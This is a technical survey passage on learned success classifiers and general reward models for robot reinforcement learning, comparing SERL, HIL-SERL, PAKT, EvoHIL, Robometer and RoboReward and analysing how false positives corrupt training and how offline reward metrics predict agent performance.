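In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to push a connector into a circuit board, route a cable into a clip and move an object from one bin to another. They used RLPD, a variant of SAC that takes half of each training batch from earlier data, such as human demonstrations. For the circuit board task, they could calculate the reward from the gripper's position because the gripper held the connector rigidly. This does not work for a cable that bends or an object that lies loose in a bin, so for the other two tasks they used classifiers that judged success from camera images.

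After 20 to 105 minutes of training per task, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. This count replaces the true return. It also gives an upper limit on regret, since no policy can succeed more than 100 percent of the time, although another policy might be faster. But the count has a margin of error. A robot that fails 3 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 trials in a row. With 20 trials, a common number in robotics, 17 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 62 to 97 percent.

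The result also depends on what people count as success. HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL, lets a person take over the robot during training to correct it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a 100 percent success rate on 12 tasks and defines success for each in words. A memory card, for example, has to be fully in its slot, but the lock must not engage, because the robot has to pull the card out again for the next attempt. The computer also started after the robot installed the memory card, a solid-state drive and a USB cable, which provided a check on the motherboard assembly that did not depend on a person's visual judgment.

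The judge in these trials has to be independent of the success classifier. If the classifier both supplies the reward and counts the successes, a robot that has learned to trigger false positives gets a perfect score.

### Log-probability or threshold

SERL's classifiers output a probability p that the task is complete, and the agent receives

r = log p

Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, instead used a threshold. They trained a robot arm on four assembly tasks, also with RLPD. If f is the raw output of the classifier,

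r = 1 if sigmoid(f) > 0.85, and r = 0 otherwise

This is the same as requiring f to exceed 1.73. The table compares the two rewards.

| Classifier's probability | log p | Threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.84 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 0.86 | −0.15 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 1 |

The logarithm distinguishes between degrees of failure, which helps only if the probability rises as the robot approaches the goal. A shadow that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward by 2.3, more than three times the increase from raising the probability from 0.5 to 1.

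A threshold removes these differences, including any that would have helped. The agent then receives no reward until it first succeeds, so Johannsmeier and Narang started with 20 demonstrations per task and had an operator step in when the robot went wrong.

Both rewards favour speed. The logarithmic reward penalises every extra step, as the discriminator reward log D does. The threshold reward favours speed through discounting. PAKT's agent takes ten actions per second and uses γ = 0.97, so if the episode ends at the first success, a success after two seconds is worth 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 at the start and one after four seconds is worth 0.30.

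### What a false positive costs

A false positive is a failure that the classifier mistakes for success. Even a low rate of false positives causes trouble, because the classifier judges every frame and a single mistake is enough to produce a false success. If it is wrong on 0.5 percent of failure frames and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in an episode of 100 frames is

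1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

At ten frames per second, 100 frames last only ten seconds. PAKT's episodes last up to 150 or 200 steps, which would raise the chance to 53 or 63 percent.

Each false success corrupts the targets from which the Q-function learns. If the robot is partway through its task and the next state is worth 0.4, the target should be 0 + 0.97 × 0.4 ≈ 0.39. If the classifier wrongly labels that state a success and the episode ends, the target is 1, and the inflated value spreads to earlier states. Ending the episode also means that the robot never records what would have happened next. PAKT's replay buffer holds 200,000 transitions, more than five hours of robot time, so a false success can stay in it throughout training.

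The agent may also learn to seek out states that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. Suppose the classifier accepts a half-inserted card, which the robot can reach in two seconds, while a proper insertion takes four. The false success then has a discounted return of 0.54 and the real one 0.30. The error rate rises during training because the robot visits the misleading state more often. A false negative usually does less harm. If the classifier misses a success on one frame and the robot stays where it is, the classifier may detect the success on the next frame. This difference is a good reason to set the threshold well above 0.5.

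Ordinary tests of a classifier are too small to rule out harmful error rates. To keep false successes below 1 percent of 100-frame episodes, the false-success rate per frame has to be about 0.01 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 independent failure images, all classified correctly. PAKT's data contain about 3,000 failure images per task. Even if the classifier were tested on all of them and made no errors, the rate per frame could still be 0.1 percent, enough for a false success in almost 10 percent of episodes.

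Real errors come in runs, because two frames a tenth of a second apart look nearly the same. Fewer episodes therefore contain an error than if errors were independent. If errors average 0.5 percent of frames but come in runs of ten, only about 5 percent of 100-frame episodes contain a false success. Runs also make it harder to filter out errors by waiting for a second frame to confirm success.

### Negative examples from the robot's own behaviour

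The most direct protection against false positives is to train the classifier on the states it mistakes for success. VICE, a 2018 method that SERL also supports, does this automatically. People supply only images of success. After each round of training, the program labels every state the robot has visited as a failure, adds it to the classifier's data, and retrains the classifier. If the robot finds a misleading state, that state soon appears many times among the failures, and the classifier gives it a lower probability of success.

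However, VICE also labels the robot's real successes as failures. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success images and visited states, and all successes look alike. If successes make up a share q of the visited states, the best possible classifier gives them a success probability of 1 / (1 + q). This is 0.99 when one visited state in a hundred is a success, but only 0.67 when half of them are. With a reward threshold of 0.85, the robot would stop receiving rewards for success once q exceeded about 18 percent. Ending each episode at the first success keeps q low. VICE also cannot help when camera images of the misleading state are identical to images of success.

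SERL's perfect scores show that an ordinary classifier, trained in advance, was good enough for cable routing and for moving objects. They are not evidence for VICE, because none of SERL's three tasks used it.

HIL-SERL also uses ordinary classifiers, which give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. For each task, an operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect around 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. If the classifier makes mistakes, the operator collects more examples of its false positives and false negatives. Luo and colleagues report that these classifiers generally exceed 95 percent accuracy on test data.

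That figure gives little information about false positives, so the false positive and false negative rates need to be reported separately. In a test set with the same proportions as the training data, a classifier that always outputs "failure" is right 83 percent of the time. An accuracy of 95 percent on 1,200 images means 60 errors. If all 60 are missed successes, the classifier misses 30 percent of successes and has no false positives. If all 60 are false positives, it is wrong on 6 percent of failure images, and almost every 100-frame episode contains a false success if the errors are independent.

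HIL-SERL's success rate of 100 percent suggests that its classifiers were much closer to the first case, or that their errors did not last. But the robots also learned from demonstrations and human corrections, which steer them towards real success even when the reward is imperfect. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data succeeded in 50 percent of trials on average, so the human data alone do not explain the result. Luo and colleagues also warn operators not to use corrections to keep guiding the robot all the way to success, because this makes the Q-function overestimate values early in training.

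PAKT collects difficult negatives from the start. During recording, the operator holds down a button whenever the task is complete, and the program labels those frames as successes and all others as failures. The recordings deliberately include half-inserted parts, tilted parts and memory cards touching the wrong slot. Training on these near misses should reduce false positives where they are most likely. Johannsmeier and Narang say this makes the reward considerably more reliable, but they give no false-positive rate and did not train a classifier without these examples for comparison.

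The trained robots succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of trials on the four tasks. The result for memory cards is an average over five training runs, and the other tasks had one run each. These success rates would be good indirect evidence for the classifiers if a person judged the trials, but the paper does not report who or what did. Its main comparison varies the robot's controller and how the operator guides the arm, and uses the same kind of reward in every condition.

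### When the lighting changes

A frozen classifier can fail when the room looks different from its training images. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EvoHIL* by changing the lighting around two kinds of robot arm. Their classifier keeps learning while the robot trains. If it learned from its own judgements, a false positive would become a training example of success and make the same mistake more likely, so they use several safeguards against this.

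The first is a stricter threshold, which requires the classifier's probability to exceed 0.95 on two consecutive frames before the robot receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. A person watching can also confirm success. If errors occurred independently on 0.5 percent of frames, requiring two in a row would reduce the chance of a false success in 100 frames from 39 percent to 0.25 percent. The benefit is much smaller if errors come in runs. At the same error rate, if each false frame has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, the chance of a false success falls only from about 10 percent to about 8 percent.

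The second safeguard is that a frame is labeled a success only if a person confirms it. All other frames are labeled provisional failures, even if the classifier has just rewarded them. This stops the classifier from reinforcing its own false positives, but a real success that the classifier detects before the person presses the button goes into the training data as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting bias with a simple formula:

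P(confirmed) = q × P(success)

Here q is the chance that the person confirms a real success. If q is 0.8, a classifier that fitted these labels perfectly would give every success a probability of 0.8, below the threshold of 0.95. The program trains on five negatives for each positive and weights the examples, so the actual outputs differ, but the labels still push the probabilities down. If q also varies with the scene or the operator's attention, the classifier may rank some failures above successes.

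Third, a new version of the classifier must score above 0.92 in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positives and negatives, on a quarter of the data that the program keeps out of training. This rules out a classifier that always answers "failure", which would score only 0.5. But a classifier that recognises every confirmed success and is wrong on 15 percent of the negatives scores 0.925 and passes. The test therefore cannot guarantee a low false-positive rate, although the higher threshold used for rewards should remove some false positives.

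When the program accepts a new version of the classifier, it moves the current classifier's parameters only a tenth of the way towards the new ones, so the reward changes gradually. It leaves rewards already in the replay buffer unchanged, whereas PEBBLE relabels them. Zhang and colleagues prefer this because it gives the Q-function a stable history, but it also keeps the rewards for earlier false successes.

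Tests of the adapting classifier used a low-cost arm on two tasks, with two scene changes during each training run. In the first task, pushing a piece of candy, the classifier's agreement with the human confirmations fell after each change and then recovered, ending at about 96 percent. Agreement for a fixed classifier dropped to about 46 percent. In the second task, putting away a medicine box, the adapting classifier fell to about 65 percent after a change and ended at about 91 percent, while the fixed one dropped to about 40 percent. Both fixed classifiers therefore did worse than guessing, which would give 50 percent agreement.

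These percentages measure agreement with the confirmations, not with real success. They come from one run per task, and the frames were not held out of training, so they probably overstate the accuracy of the adapting classifier. Its effect on the robots' performance is better evidence. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93 percent of trials with the candy and 73 percent with the box, compared with 70 and 47 percent without the adapting classifier. Each figure comes from a single trained policy tested 30 or 60 times, but the choice of trials alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 20 points in both tasks.

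HIL-SERL did much worse under the same lighting, with 20 and 15 percent. The reward explains only part of that gap, because EvoHIL also trained its policy on recordings relit by a separate program, and HIL-SERL did not. A change in lighting can make the policy fail even when it runs without any reward. HIL-SERL's success rate with the candy fell from 97 percent in the original lighting to 37 percent after the mildest change.

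### Robometer, a reward model for many robots

A separate classifier for each task takes only minutes to train, but someone has to collect new images and look for new mistakes every time. A general-purpose reward model takes a written instruction and a video and judges how well the robot is following the instruction. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, built such a model from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on more than a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot or human body.

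For each frame of a video, Robometer outputs an estimate of progress between 0 and 1 and a probability of success. It learns progress from successful demonstrations, where the target for frame t of a T-frame recording is t / T. Operators often keep recording after they have finished, so the researchers looked at ten recordings from each source and estimated where the task usually ends.

This method cannot label failures. A robot that lifts a cup and drops it has made progress and lost it again, and nobody has recorded how much. Robometer therefore also learns from comparisons. It sees two videos with one instruction and predicts which carries out the instruction better. The program creates the answers without new human labels, in three ways:

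- It pairs a successful attempt with a failed or less successful attempt at the same task.
- It pairs a video of the requested task with a video of another task, whose progress target is 0 throughout.
- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work, and prefers the original.

The network processes both videos together. Liang and colleagues also tried scoring each video separately and using the Bradley-Terry loss to compare the scores, but that model ranked attempts much less accurately.

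The Robometer paper tests its model on recordings from three universities that were not in the training data, using two main measures. The first is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. The second is Kendall's rank correlation, which is closely related to the trajectory alignment coefficient. Here it measures how well the final rewards rank attempts at the same task by outcome (failed, partly successful or successful). The table compares Robometer with RoboReward, another general-purpose reward model from 2026, which gives scores from 1 to 5.

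| Reward model | Correlation with time | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, prompted for progress | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, progress training only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
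| Robometer, complete | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A rank correlation of 0.64 means that about 82 percent of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties. In the last three rows, adding comparisons raised the rank correlation from 0.31 to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The correlation with time hardly changed, which is not surprising, because a reward equal to the elapsed time would correlate perfectly with time in every successful video, whatever the robot did.

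A third test checks whether the reward depends on the instruction. Liang and colleagues took successful videos of several tasks and computed the reward for every combination of video and instruction. A good reward model gives high rewards to the matching combinations, which lie on the diagonal of the resulting table (a confusion matrix), and low rewards to the others. Robometer had the clearest diagonal of the models they compared. In a related test with pairs of videos of different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 98 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 83 percent when both videos showed the same task and differed only in how well the robot did it.

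### Rewards for handling the wrong object

The most revealing comparison used a physical robot arm that had to take a bowl out of a dish rack in a cluttered scene and put it on the table. The arm's existing general policy succeeded in 20 percent of attempts. A SAC-style learner then trained for about 40 minutes to steer that policy, using rewards from either Robometer or the smaller RoboReward model.

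The agent received −1 at each step before success and 0 at success, plus the reward model's output between 0 and 1. Waiting near the goal with an estimated progress of 0.9 therefore still gave a reward of −0.1 per step. The reward model's output also determined when an episode ended, which was at a success probability above 0.6 for Robometer and at the top score of 5 for RoboReward.

| Reward model | True successes reported | False successes reported | Success rate after training |
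|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

Only 12 percent of the episodes that RoboReward scored as successes were real successes. It often gave the top score when the robot moved an object other than the bowl, which ended the episode early. Even so, the agent's success rate rose from 20 to 55 percent, compared with 85 percent for the other agent. Each agent had 20 trials, so the difference is 11 successes against 17, or about two standard errors.

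In a second task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave the top score when the corn landed near the pot, and the program then moved on to the lid. The trained agent dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20 percent. With Robometer, the success rate rose to 70 percent.

RoboReward is designed mainly to score finished attempts. In these experiments, it judged the video at every step, up to 240 times per episode in the first task, and a single top score ended the episode. It therefore had many more chances to give a false positive than it would in its intended use. Scoring only finished attempts would not have solved the problem entirely, because an attempt that ended with the wrong object on the table could still have received a 5. RoboReward is also designed to take instructions into account,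 and its training data include successful videos paired with new instructions that the robot did not carry out.

Robometer's record of no false positives is also based on only 18 reported successes, so the true share of false ones could be as high as 15 percent. In another test by Liang and colleagues, Robometer missed on average 23 percent of the failures in 100 recordings of seven tasks. In the CriticHack experiments, training on Robometer's reward made a simulated robot open the wrong drawer more often, which shows that Robometer too can reward handling the wrong object.

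The two columns of counts also come from different training runs. An agent rewarded for moving the wrong object will do so more often, which produces more false positives. The 45 false successes therefore reflect both the reward model's errors and the behaviour those errors encouraged. To compare the error rates alone, researchers would have to run both models on the same recordings.

### Which offline scores predicted success

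Liang and colleagues tested whether better scores on recordings lead to better agents. They trained three versions of Robometer on simulated tasks and used each to train SAC agents on two new tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five runs per version. The next table gives each version's scores on recordings of unseen tasks. The last column is the average difference in final reward between successful and failed attempts.

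| Version | Correlation with time | Rank correlation | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress training only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Progress, comparisons and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Agents trained with the third version learned fastest on both tasks, needing a quarter to half as many steps as agents rewarded only at the end. This version also did best on all three scores. Its correlation with time was barely better than the first version's, but its rank correlation and its gap between success and failure were clearly better. With three versions and two tasks, this is modest evidence that the last two scores are more useful.

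The correlation with time can also be misleading. When Liang and colleagues trained the original vision-language model on a new collection of robot failures, its correlation with time was 0.73, higher than the 0.65 of a Robometer model not trained on that collection. But its rank correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.44 for Robometer, and it gave successes and failures almost the same final reward, so an agent trained on those rewards would have gained little by succeeding.

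There is less evidence from physical robots, because only RoboReward and Robometer were compared on them. Robometer had the better correlation with time, rank correlation and failure detection, and it also produced better agents, so any of these scores would have been enough to choose the better model. None of them indicated how large the difference would be. The rank correlations were 0.50 and 0.64, but one model reported 45 false successes and the other reported none.

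Robometer also did better when Liang and colleagues trained a robot only on recordings of successful and failed attempts at two tasks, using the offline algorithm IQL. With Robometer's rewards, the robot succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as with the best alternative. RoboReward did about as well as a reward given only at the end of a successful attempt. That simple reward is a useful control, but they did not test the zero and constant rewards that offline tests also need.

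RoboReward has its own benchmark, RoboRewardBench, which measures the average error on the five-point scale. The larger RoboReward model has an error of 0.67, GPT-5 mini 0.69 and the smaller RoboReward model 0.85. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data has an error of 0.75, so Robometer's method does better than the smaller RoboReward model, as it did in the robot experiments. But GPT-5 mini is also near the top, although it ranked attempts poorly in the tests by Liang and colleagues. They attribute the difference to the benchmark's coarse scale and its use of only the final frame. The two tests also used different prompts.

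An average error doesn't distinguish frequent small errors from occasional large ones, and that distinction matters most to an agent. A model that is one point off in two thirds of cases has an average error of 0.67, and so does a model that is right in five cases out of six but gives a 5 instead of a 1 in the sixth. The first might still rank most attempts correctly, while the second would regularly end an episode and reward a complete failure.

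The confusion matrix comes closest to testing the fault that appeared on the robot, because it shows whether a model rewards the wrong task. But its videos came from randomly chosen tasks, and a model can often tell a towel from a bowl without following what the robot does. A harder test would use videos from a single cluttered scene in which the robot successfully moves each object in turn, and count how often the model reports success when the instruction names a different object.
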